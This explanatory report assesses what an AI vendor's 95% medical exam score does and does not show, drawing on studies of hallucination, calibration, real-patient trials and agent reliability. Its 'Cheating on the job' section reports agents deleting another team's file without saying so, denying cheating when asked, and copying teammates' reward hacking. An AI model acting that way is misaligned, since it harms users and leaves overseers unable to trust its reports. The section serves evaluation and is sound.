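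Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Carbon's net score can't have been higher than 64, because three versions of Fable 5.2 took the top places with 67, 65 and 64. Since Carbon gave so few wrong answers, this means it got at most about 660 out of 1,000 questions right, but it also got at most about 45 wrong.

Which model suits the clinic better depends on what happens to declined questions. If a nurse answers them the same day, Carbon's caution is quite valuable. If patients would otherwise wait three weeks for a reply, Fable's extra correct answers might outweigh its extra mistakes.

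A low hallucination rate does not by itself make a model useful. The next lowest rate was 8%, from LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model that presumably declines most questions. A program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have a hallucination rate of 0% and a net score of 0.

These rates don't fall steadily as models improve. The following figures come from an earlier set of questions, so they aren't comparable with those above:

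| Earlier model | Hallucination rate | Later model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92% | GPT-6 Astra | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36% | Claude Opus 5 | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 64% | Claude Fable 5.1 | 73% |

GPT-6 Astra's improvement came without loss of accuracy, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). This is good evidence that developers can reduce fabrication without making a model less knowledgeable. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5, by contrast, answered more often when uncertain than its predecessor did, yet its net score was 7 points higher. A clinic that upgraded because of the higher score would have got a model more inclined to guess.

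Fable 5.1 is the clearest example of a model that leads on accuracy but rarely abstains. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported its accuracy as 67.2%, the highest it had measured up to then. The model failed to give the right answer to nearly a third of the questions, but it declined to attempt only 6.6% of them.

Its predecessor, Fable 5, had an accuracy of 65.4%. Multiplying each model's hallucination rate by its share of questions not answered correctly gives about 24% wrong answers for Fable 5.1 and 22% for Fable 5. Both therefore have a net score of about 43. If a wrong answer lost 9 points instead of 1, Fable 5 would score higher despite its lower accuracy, with −133 against −147. Neither score would justify using the model in a clinic, though both models might decline to answer more often if the instructions stated the penalty.

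Models have improved a great deal on this test. When Artificial Analysis (2025) published the first results in November 2025, even the best models scored slightly above zero, so they were wrong almost as often as they were right. A year later, Fable 5.2 scored 67 on a new version of the test, after the company had removed questions that had become too easy.

The questions are still difficult, so the clinic shouldn't expect 12% of Fable's replies to patients to be wrong. The test is more useful for showing what a model tends to do when it doesn't know the answer. The vendor should be able to give the clinic the results for the health questions alone.

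### Confidence that helps to find errors

To abstain at the right times, a model needs a way to tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones. Its confidence is calibrated if it matches how often answers given at that confidence are correct. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain, it rains on about 80% of those days.

Pretrained models can be surprisingly good at estimating how likely their answers are to be right. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's results for GPT-4, whose probabilities for the options A, B, C and D closely matched how often each was right. The match was worse after reinforcement learning, which is further training that rewards preferred replies. Müller and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which larger models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and could also judge their own answers to some extent.

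Calibration alone isn't enough, however. Here are two imaginary models that each answer 1,000 questions and get 950 right:

| | Stated confidence | Answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 1,000 | 950 |
| Model B | 99% | 900 | 891 |
| | 59% | 100 | 59 |

Both models are perfectly calibrated, but Model A has the same confidence in every answer, so its confidence can't be used to find its 50 mistakes. If the clinic sent every reply with a confidence below 90% to a nurse, the nurse would receive 100 of Model B's replies. Those would contain 41 of its 50 mistakes, and only the other nine would reach patients.

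The vendor's product may not show patients or staff any figure of this kind. The underlying model may produce well-calibrated probabilities for four listed options, but a patient's question doesn't come with options. The product could prompt the model to state its confidence in words or as a percentage, but then the clinic would have to check whether that confidence matched the model's accuracy. If a doctor marked 100 replies with a stated confidence of 95% and found 15 wrong, the stated confidence would be too high.

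Disagreement between repeated attempts is another warning sign. A method called semantic entropy groups written replies by meaning, so that "two tablets" and "take 2 pills" count as the same answer.

Sometimes the model should ask a question rather than guess or decline, as when a patient doesn't say which tablets she has started. The clinic should therefore include messages with missing information in its trial. It should also include messages that the model ought to be able to answer, because a model that passed everything to a nurse would make no mistakes but wouldn't save any work.

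### How readers judge a confident answer

Warnings work only if people heed them, and people also respond to signs of confidence unrelated to accuracy. In a 2025 paper, *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed people questions with a language model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. They then compared those estimates with the model's internal confidence and with the right answers.

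People who read the model's normal explanations generally overestimated its accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, although the answers were no more accurate. When the explanations were reworded to express doubt where the model's internal confidence was low, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

So the model had useful information about its own uncertainty, but its usual wording didn't convey it. The participants were answering general knowledge and exam-style questions with nothing at stake. Patients might read a reply about their own health more carefully, but they might also be more willing to believe a long and reassuring one. The clinic could reduce the problem by having the software add a plain warning to low-confidence replies, provided the confidence had passed the kind of check described above.

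Having staff read each reply is a weaker safeguard than it seems. Müller and colleagues describe research in which a model's help made people better at checking factual claims, but made them worse when the model was convincingly wrong.

In one study, 193 people without professional AI experience tried to provoke errors from language models and then rated the replies. On a scale from −1 to 1, they gave the models 0.34 for factual accuracy, but only 0.18 for how well users could verify the sources and 0.09 for presenting information without misleading them. Nobody checked whether the replies were true, so these ratings are only impressions. But the users seem to have been bothered less by errors than by being unable to recognize them.

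### Invented court cases

The best-documented examples of professionals trusting fabricated answers come from law. In 2023, two New York lawyers submitted a brief in a passenger's injury claim against the airline Avianca. The brief cited six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it had answered yes. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

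Many others have done the same since. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about material that AI systems invented, mostly false citations. By the end of 2025, it contained more than 500 cases from courts in many countries. Some cases involve lawyers, and many involve people who represented themselves.

The database doesn't show how often models invent citations. Nobody counts the documents in which a model's citations were all correct, or those in which a lawyer removed a false one before filing. The total could rise because more people are using AI, or because judges and opposing lawyers are checking more carefully, even if the models were getting better.

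On Kalai and colleagues' account, we would expect models to fabricate citations. The format is highly regular, with two names, a volume, a court and a year, so a model can easily learn to write one that looks right. But no pattern links a particular legal point to a particular page number, and many decisions appear only a few times in the training text.

Candidates don't have to cite cases in the multiple-choice half of the bar exam, so a score on it doesn't show whether a model makes up citations. Artificial Analysis runs a more relevant test, based on tasks from the legal AI company Harvey. The test compares each finished piece of work with the documents supplied for the task and gives no credit if the work contains a significant fabrication, even if it meets every other requirement.

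A false citation is also one of the easiest fabrications to catch. Anyone with access to a legal database can look for the case in a minute or two, though some lawyers didn't. Patients are in a worse position, because a made-up claim that two drugs are safe together has no reference number to look up. If the clinic's product cites medical guidelines, software can check that each one exists, but a person still has to check that it supports the advice.

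### People bluff too

Students guess on exams, so some exams have penalised wrong answers to discourage it. Kalai and colleagues list several, including India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine and older versions of the American SAT. When psychologists ask people about places or products that don't exist, some claim to have heard of them, and doctors can be overconfident too.

It would therefore be unfair to compare a model that fabricates answers with an ideal doctor who always knows what she doesn't know. AA-Omniscience's figures don't include results for people on the same questions, and most doctors asked about law or software would do much worse than the models. They would probably also decline to answer far more often, but these results don't show how much more often.

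People usually change their behaviour when the consequences change. A candidate in the Spanish medical exam who is 30% sure of an answer should mark it, because the scoring rewards her for it. At work the next week, she would be expected to ask a colleague. The clinic can test whether the vendor's model adjusts similarly by sending it the same few hundred messages twice, first telling it to answer only if it is at least 50% sure, then only if it is at least 95% sure. If it answers just as many the second time and still gets more than one in twenty of them wrong, telling it to be careful isn't enough.

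## Comparing exam results with results in real use

None of the models in the tests described so far had to deal with a patient, so the clinic still has to judge the extrapolation step, from exam questions to the work itself. Researchers have checked this step for doctors by comparing exam scores with patient deaths in hospital, and they found a real but small link. The evidence for models comes from patients' records, conversations with members of the public, simulated cases and working clinics, and it is mixed.

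### Matching exam questions with patients' records

Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* that researchers should check a medical benchmark against hospital data before anyone relies on it. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. The team looked at the 100 most cited papers on medical language models from the previous five years and found that 60% had tested models on public benchmarks made from medical exams. The most common was MedQA, which consists of multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam.

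To check MedQA, Alaa and colleagues converted the correct answer to each question, either a drug or a diagnosis, to a standard medical code. They then searched a large academic hospital's records for ten notes in which a doctor had listed the same drug or diagnosis under "Assessment and Plan". For instance, they would match a question with the answer "gout" to ten patients whose doctors had written down gout. A model that gets the question right because it knows about gout should do well on those ten patients too.

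These are the results for seven models:

| Model | Exam questions correct | Real cases correct | Real cases correct where the exam answer was right | Real cases correct where the exam answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 40% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
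| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |

The first three columns of figures come from the paper, and the last is an approximation calculated from them. For example, JSL MedLlama answered 61% of the exam questions correctly, and it got 49% of the cases that went with those questions right. Since it got 37% of all the cases right, it must have got about 18% of the cases that went with the questions it missed (0.61 × 0.49 + 0.39 × 0.18 ≈ 0.37).

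Exam scores did not help in choosing between these models. Alaa and colleagues call the correlation between exam scores and results on real cases "modest", but in the seven rows above it is −0.06, which is practically zero. This is partly because GPT-4 often gave no answer when shown a real note. Without GPT-4, the correlation is 0.18. Seven models are far too few to estimate the correlation precisely, and these results are compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.7.

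Within a single model, the exam was more informative than Alaa and colleagues suggest. They point out that a model is only slightly more accurate on real cases matching the questions it got right than on real cases overall. But the overall figure includes those same cases, so it is fairer to compare them with cases matching the questions it got wrong. Four of the seven models were at least 27 percentage points more accurate on cases matching questions they got right, so their exam results partly reflected which drugs and diseases they knew. Yet all but one of the models got fewer than half of the real cases right even on subjects they apparently knew.

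Real cases are harder partly because they come without answer options. Alaa and colleagues found that accuracy on MedQA itself fell as they added more options. Hospital notes also mention many irrelevant conditions, drugs and tests. Some of the difficulty may come from matching exam questions to real cases by their answers, since a note that lists gout may be mainly about a broken hip. Alaa and colleagues more or less concede this when they say that a shared answer may be a poor measure of similarity between cases.

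These models are old and fairly weak, and none scored close to 95%, so the table doesn't show how the vendor's model would perform. The method is more useful to the clinic than the numbers. Alaa and colleagues suggest that hospitals test public benchmarks against their own records and publish only the result, so that no patient data leaves the building. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language model benchmarks, raises the same concern well beyond medicine and offers a checklist for people who design such tests.

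### Members of the public with a model's help

The study closest to the clinic's plan had ordinary people use a chatbot. Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024 for *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a 2026 paper in Nature Medicine. Each participant read one or two of ten scenarios, such as a student suddenly getting a terrible headache at the cinema. They then chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

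The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. Three groups each had a chatbot running on GPT-4o (340 people), Llama 3 (343) or Command R+ (314). The 301 people in the control group could use anything they would normally use at home, which mostly meant an internet search or their own knowledge. Each group supplied 600 answers.

Bean and colleagues also gave the scenarios directly to the models, with no person in between:

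| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chooses the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who used a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did about as well on the course of action but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. At that ratio, if a third of the answers in the chatbot groups included a relevant condition, about 47% did in the control group. People would have named relevant conditions more often by searching the internet than by using a model.

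The success rate fell in two stages. Given the whole scenario, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time, but they did so in only about 69% of conversations with participants. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16 the participant's first message left out something important. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. The second drop came after the models made their suggestions. They suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions that participants finally listed, 38.7% were correct, so participants were hardly better at picking out the correct suggestions than if they had chosen at random. One participant explained that the AI had "seemed pretty confident", which is the same weakness for confident explanations that Steyvers and colleagues found in readers.

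Not all of the failures were the participants' fault. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar messages. One was advised to lie down in a dark room, and the other to seek emergency care.

Exam scores would not have predicted this. Bean and colleagues selected 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in their scenarios and compared each model's score with its users' results. In all 30 combinations of model and scenario, the model scored higher on the questions than its users did at naming conditions. In several cases, the model scored above 80% while its users scored below 20%, and the models' scores were largely unrelated to their users' results.

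High marks for medical knowledge were a misleading guide to whether the models would choose the right course of action, even before a member of the public was involved. The models could name the condition almost every time, yet on their own they chose the wrong action in between a third and a half of cases. The clinic's patients would depend on this judgement of urgency. Unfortunately, no separate group of doctors did the same task, and doctors might also disagree about whether a written case needs an urgent appointment today or a routine one next week.

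All three models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether real users would benefit. A model that asked two or three good questions before answering could probably prevent much of the first loss. The second loss depends on how people read the reply, and more medical knowledge doesn't obviously reduce it. The participants also weren't ill. Someone with a real headache can describe it without a script and has more reason to read the reply carefully, but may be frightened or in too much pain to type.

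Professionals also have trouble using a model's advice. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which doctors with a language model were only slightly better at diagnosis than doctors without one. In both studies, the AI alone did better than the people using it.

### Microsoft's diagnostic system

Results are much more favourable when a system investigates a case by itself, without members of the public involved. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced such results on 22 October, the day the study appeared in Science. The system, MAI-DxO, has several AI agents act as a panel of doctors who question the patient, order tests and debate possible diagnoses. The patient is simulated, and the system has to ask for facts instead of getting them all at the start.

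Physicians worked through the same kinds of case:

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency department cases | 80% | 47% |

The physicians in the first row could look things up. The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* that they got 22% without textbooks or the internet, and that there were 304 journal cases. MAI-DxO also ordered fewer tests. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) that MAI-DxO's estimated costs were between a third and a half of the doctors'.

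Gaps of 47 and 33 percentage points are far too large to dismiss. The system had no list of options, so it couldn't have used the exam tricks that worked on the imaginary Glianorex. The usual objection is that the physicians were generalists, whereas hospitals send cases like those in the journal to specialists or teams. This is a fair objection to any claim that the system is better than the best medical care. It matters less to a clinic whose doctors are generalists, although those doctors would know when to refer a patient.

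The physicians did 11 points better on the typical cases than on the very hard ones, as one would expect, but MAI-DxO did 3 points worse. The typical cases may not have been easier in every respect, because a published case comes with a confirmed diagnosis and a thorough write-up, while an emergency department record may lack the one fact that would settle the diagnosis. Still, it would have been wrong to infer from the 83% on the very hard cases that MAI-DxO would do better on typical ones.

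Much of the system's success comes from the underlying models. Microsoft tried it with models from five companies, and IT之家 reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 gave the best results, which the panel arrangement improved further. GPT-5.2, released between those two, missed just one of 203 questions on the Spanish medical exam. Models from this family outscore doctors on exams and also outdid them at diagnosis, so the exam results correctly indicated which would do better. However, they were a poor guide to the error rate, which was about one in 200 on the exam and one in five on the emergency cases.

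### How far simulated cases close the gap

The clinic can learn more from MAI-DxO's score of 80% on simulated emergency cases than from a score of 95% on an exam, because in the simulated cases MAI-DxO had to decide what to ask and name the diagnosis itself.

But a simulation makes it easy to get a clear answer. If the system asks whether the pain spreads to the arm, the reply comes from a case that a doctor has written up in medical terms. A real patient might say "not really, well, my shoulder a bit, but I slept on it funny". The New England Journal of Medicine also publishes its cases with the solutions, so some of them may have been in a model's training data.

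Bean and colleagues repeated their whole experiment with a language model playing the patient, in 300 conversations. The artificial patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, nearly twice as often as the real participants, and chose the right action 57.3% of the time. They also varied much less than real people given the same scenario. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten artificial patients chose the right action or none did.

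The simulation also predicted poorly which scenarios would go badly. In scenarios where the artificial patients did 10 points better at choosing an action, real participants did only 2 or 3 points better on average. For naming conditions, the two sets of results were unrelated. The clinic can use artificial patients to catch obvious faults cheaply, and a product that fails with them is unlikely to do well with real patients. A product that passes still needs a trial with people.

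EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation established nothing about patient outcomes. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study of real patients. That study should be more useful to the clinic than another set of written cases.

### A trial in Kenyan clinics

One large trial has followed real patients to see how they fared. It took place at Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, see most patients there without a doctor. Penda's AI Consult tool reads the notes officers type during a visit and raises an alert if something looks wrong. Michigan Public (2026) describes how an officer named Njeri heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining a baby. She credits the tool with helping her catch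 a possible heart defect, and said that on any other day the child would have gone home. A specialist later confirmed the defect.

In the first results, from a study of nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics, OpenAI and Penda reported 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool, according to Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here*. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), the report on that study, all the officers surveyed said the tool had improved their care, and 75% called the improvement substantial.

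Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomized trial, published in Nature Medicine in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts reviewed the cases to decide which patients' treatment had failed within 14 days.

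Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the group with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the group without it. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. The raw figures slightly favour the control group, but patients were spread very unevenly between the clinics. One busy clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the patients in the tool group and only 9% of those in the control group, so the raw percentages partly compare one neighbourhood with another.

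Agweyu and colleagues conclude that the tool was safe and that any benefit is probably modest. Their best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, from a baseline of only about 20. That would be a worthwhile improvement for four US cents a visit, but the trial was too small to confirm it.

Reviewers also compared the notes from 2,000 visits. Officers with the tool had 1.74 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and 1.71 times the odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan. But antibiotic prescribing, malaria treatment and the management of high blood pressure were much the same in both groups. The tool may have improved what officers wrote down more than what they did, in which case a clinic that judged it by the notes alone would have overestimated its benefit.

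A panel of experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts and rated 91.8% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these visits, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. In 71.6% of the visits, the panel thought the officer's decision wasn't justified. Like Bean and colleagues' participants, the officers often didn't make full use of good advice, even though they were trained and had the patient in the room.

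The tool used GPT-4o, which is now old, and a better model might give better advice. It is harder to say whether officers would follow it. Because the trial used only one model, it can't show whether a higher exam score would have meant fewer treatment failures. It does give a rough idea of how much benefit is lost between exam results and patient outcomes. A model that did well on medical exams gave mostly good advice, and the advice improved the notes, but the effect on patients was too small to detect among more than 9,000 people.

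The Kenyan officers could also filter out the model's unsafe advice before it reached patients. If the vendor's product replies to patients directly, nobody will do that. The 4.2% isn't an estimate of how often unsafe advice would reach patients, because the panel looked only at visits where the model had already detected a serious problem. But those are the visits where bad advice could do the most harm.

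### Cheating on the job

A model that handles appointments and records needs to be honest about its work as well as competent. Licensing bodies check an applicant's character separately because the exam doesn't test it. The closest equivalent for models is a test of how they act as agents, carrying out tasks with software tools instead of just answering questions.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space on a shared storage system. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using,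 and finished without reporting the deletion.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so small differences in the table mean little, but margins of that size can't explain the difference between 0.8% and 62.8%. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself and keeps the scenarios private so that developers can't train on them. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers, which gives it some interest in staying on good terms with them.

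A model's ability is a poor guide to how often it cheats. The seven lowest rates all belong to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which also make some of the most capable models. But Google's Gemini 4 models, which are just as recent, cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs. Two of those Gemini models had the lowest hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience, so a model can be careful about what it claims to know and still cheat to finish a task. A multiple-choice exam can't show this, because the worst a model can do in one is pick the wrong option.

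These figures matter less if the clinic's product only drafts replies than if it can book, cancel, refer or close messages. An agent told to clear the inbox by five o'clock could mark forty unanswered messages as dealt with. The clinic would be unwise to rely on asking the agent afterwards whether it had done this. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it when asked.

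Cheating rates also depend heavily on the setting. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, with 94% of those who saw this going on to cheat. When an AI reviewer rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. The behavior carried over to a fresh problem, where the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that hadn't.

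A low rate for a single agent therefore may not hold for a product in which one agent sorts the messages, another drafts replies and a third updates the records. The clinic should test the agents together on copies of its own systems, and compare what they report with what they changed.

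## Deciding what a score supports and what else to ask for

A score like the vendor's 95% is good evidence for some of the conclusions people draw from it, but several others need a different kind of evidence.

| Conclusion | Does the score support it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The model can produce the knowledge that the exam tests | Supported | Guessing and clues in the options can't account for 95%, and a memorised fact is still a fact it can produce |
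| It beats an older model on these exams | Supported if both took the same questions with similar instructions | Instructions alone moved GPT-4's bar exam accuracy by almost nine points |
| It would do about as well on next year's exam | Supported if the questions were new to it and the vendor hasn't changed it since | Leaked questions can hide a higher error rate on new ones |
| It outscores most doctors | Supported for the doctors who took that exam | A rank depends on who else is in the group |
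| It knows the easy material | Supported for easy exam questions, which researchers have checked directly | Exams leave out everyday tasks that no examiner would think to set |
| It will give the same answer tomorrow | Unsupported | It answered each question once |
| It will say when it is unsure | Unsupported | A confident error costs no more than a blank |
| It can do the rest of the job, such as spotting an urgent message | Unsupported | Models that nearly always named the right condition often misjudged its urgency |
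| Patients will make good decisions with its help | Unsupported | People with a chatbot did no better than people without one |
| It is as safe as a licensed professional | Unsupported | The score ignores how harmful each error is, and a licence also requires supervised practice |

A conclusion that a score doesn't support may still be true. Microsoft's MAI-DxO did better than generalist physicians on simulated cases, so some product may well turn out to be as safe as a doctor at certain tasks. The clinic would need studies of those tasks to find out.

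The clinic could conclude more from a low score than it can from a high one. A model that got four in ten exam questions wrong would probably get plenty of patients' questions wrong too, and the clinic could reject it without further testing. The 95% score shows only that the vendor's model passes this first check. Hughes (2026) reports in *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap* that Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI, thinks the industry's biggest obstacle is proving that its tools work.

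### Four kinds of reliability

Engineers don't certify an aircraft on its average performance. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, looked at how aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries judge reliability, and adapted the methods to AI agents. (Kapoor and another member of the team, Narayanan, had criticised OpenAI's use of exam scores in 2023.) They propose twelve metrics in four groups, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

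| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated attempts at a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Choice of actions | Whether the agent takes the same kinds of step each time |
| | Order of actions | Whether it takes them in the same order |
| | Resources | Whether cost, time and computing stay similar |
| Robustness | Faults | How much accuracy survives when tools fail |
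| | Environment | How much survives when data formats or tool names change |
| | Wording | How much survives when the instructions use different words |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | How often a success has higher confidence than a failure |
| | Brier score | Calibration and discrimination in one figure |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
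| | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they happen |

The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve looking things up online and working with files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent has to check who the customer is, change bookings and issue refunds. These tasks are fairly close to what the clinic's product would do with appointments, but there were only 26 of them, because other researchers had found mistakes in 24 of the original 50.

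Each agent attempted every task five times. In further runs, the team reworded the instructions, changed the data format, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

Accuracy rose rapidly over those 24 months, but overall reliability (the average of consistency, robustness and predictability) improved only slightly. Reliability gains were moderate on the airline tasks and barely visible on GAIA.

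Agents often failed a task they had completed on another attempt. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of tackling a task. Most agents coped well with broken tools and altered data, but many did worse when the same instruction was worded differently. That is a problem for a clinic, because its patients all write differently.

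Calibration improved noticeably. Discrimination improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The newest models also broke far fewer rules. Their most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, and serious violations were rare.

The lack of progress on consistency is partly due to the formula. For each task, outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. With five attempts, it is 1 if all succeed, 0.36 if four do, and 0.04 if three do, but it is also 1 if all five fail. An agent that improved from a 10% chance of success on every task to a 90% chance would score 0.64 both times, despite having become much more useful. The metric separates consistency from accuracy, as Rabanser and colleagues intended, but a clinic cares about both. The clinic should therefore also ask for pass^k,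 which rises only when repeated attempts succeed.

The predictability score has a different weakness. Models A and B were equally accurate and equally well calibrated, but only Model B reported lower confidence in most of its mistakes. Model B's discrimination is 0.88, counting ties as half, while Model A's is 0.5, the same as tossing a coin. But their Brier scores are almost equal, at 0.97 for Model B and 0.95 for Model A, and the overall score uses only the Brier score. The clinic should therefore ask for discrimination separately, since it shows whether the model's confidence can help a nurse decide which replies to check.

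Rabanser and colleagues calculate safety by multiplying the chance of a violation by its average severity and subtracting the result from 1. A catastrophic violation has a severity of 1 and a minor one 0.25. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, and so does an agent that commits a catastrophic one in 1%. The team keeps safety out of the overall average because averaging can hide rare disasters, but this example shows that the safety score can hide them too.

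The study is also limited because a language model judged the violations and each set of tasks used a single software setup. The newest models it tested, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are already behind the best ones on sale, so the clinic should ask for the same measurements on its own product.

### What exactly the vendor is claiming

Suppose the vendor responds with a figure of 99.5% reliability. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that such a claim is meaningful only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the conditions it covers, and documented evidence.

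For the clinic, a failure might be any reply that a doctor would have to correct before sending. Telling a patient to wait when she needs an ambulance is a failure, and so is giving the right advice after looking up another patient's record. The conditions might be adult patients, text messages in English, and no children's doses. If a father writes about his four-year-old, the claim doesn't cover the reply, and the product should pass the message to a person.

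Pan and colleagues count a response as a success when the system detects that it lacks support for an answer and passes the question on. This is sensible for measuring safety, but a product could then score 100% by passing on every message, so the clinic should record answers, referrals to staff and errors separately.

The evidence also goes out of date. Pan and colleagues say that somebody has to test the affected parts again whenever a developer changes the model, its instructions, its tools or the surrounding workflow. A doctor who moves to a new clinic mostly keeps her skills, but a small change to a product's instructions could invalidate a test result from the month before.

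They also warn against treating a count of incidents as a rate. "Only four complaints since March" could mean four in 400 conversations or four in 400,000. The count also leaves out patients who never realised the advice was wrong.

### How many perfect answers are enough

Suppose the clinic sends the product 200 messages and a doctor finds nothing wrong with any of the replies. That is encouraging, but a product with a small failure rate could easily get through 200 messages by luck. If each reply has a chance p of failing, and failures are independent, the chance of n good replies in a row is:

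(1 − p)^n

To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result, set this to 5% and solve for p. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If all 200 replies in a test are perfect, the upper 95% bound on the rate of bad replies is 1.5%. A clinic that receives 200 messages a week therefore can't rule out an average of three bad replies a week, though the true number might be zero.

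A single failure makes the requirement considerably harder to meet. The 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7 after one failure and 6.3 after two:

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

The vendor's best exam result, one miss in 203 medical questions, looks less secure on this basis because it is compatible with an error rate of up to 2.3% on similar questions.

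The formula requires independent trials, so fifty messages sent four times each don't count as 200 trials. The messages also have to be representative. If the vendor chooses them, or if the clinic leaves out the rambling ones because they are tedious to mark, the bound applies only to messages like those tested.

At 200 messages a week, the clinic would need almost three years to collect 30,000, and the vendor would surely have replaced the model by then. Fifty clinics of that size could do it in three weeks if they used the same version and agreed on what counted as a failure. A vendor with many customers can therefore prove a very low failure rate much more easily than any one clinic can.

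### Giving more weight to harmful errors

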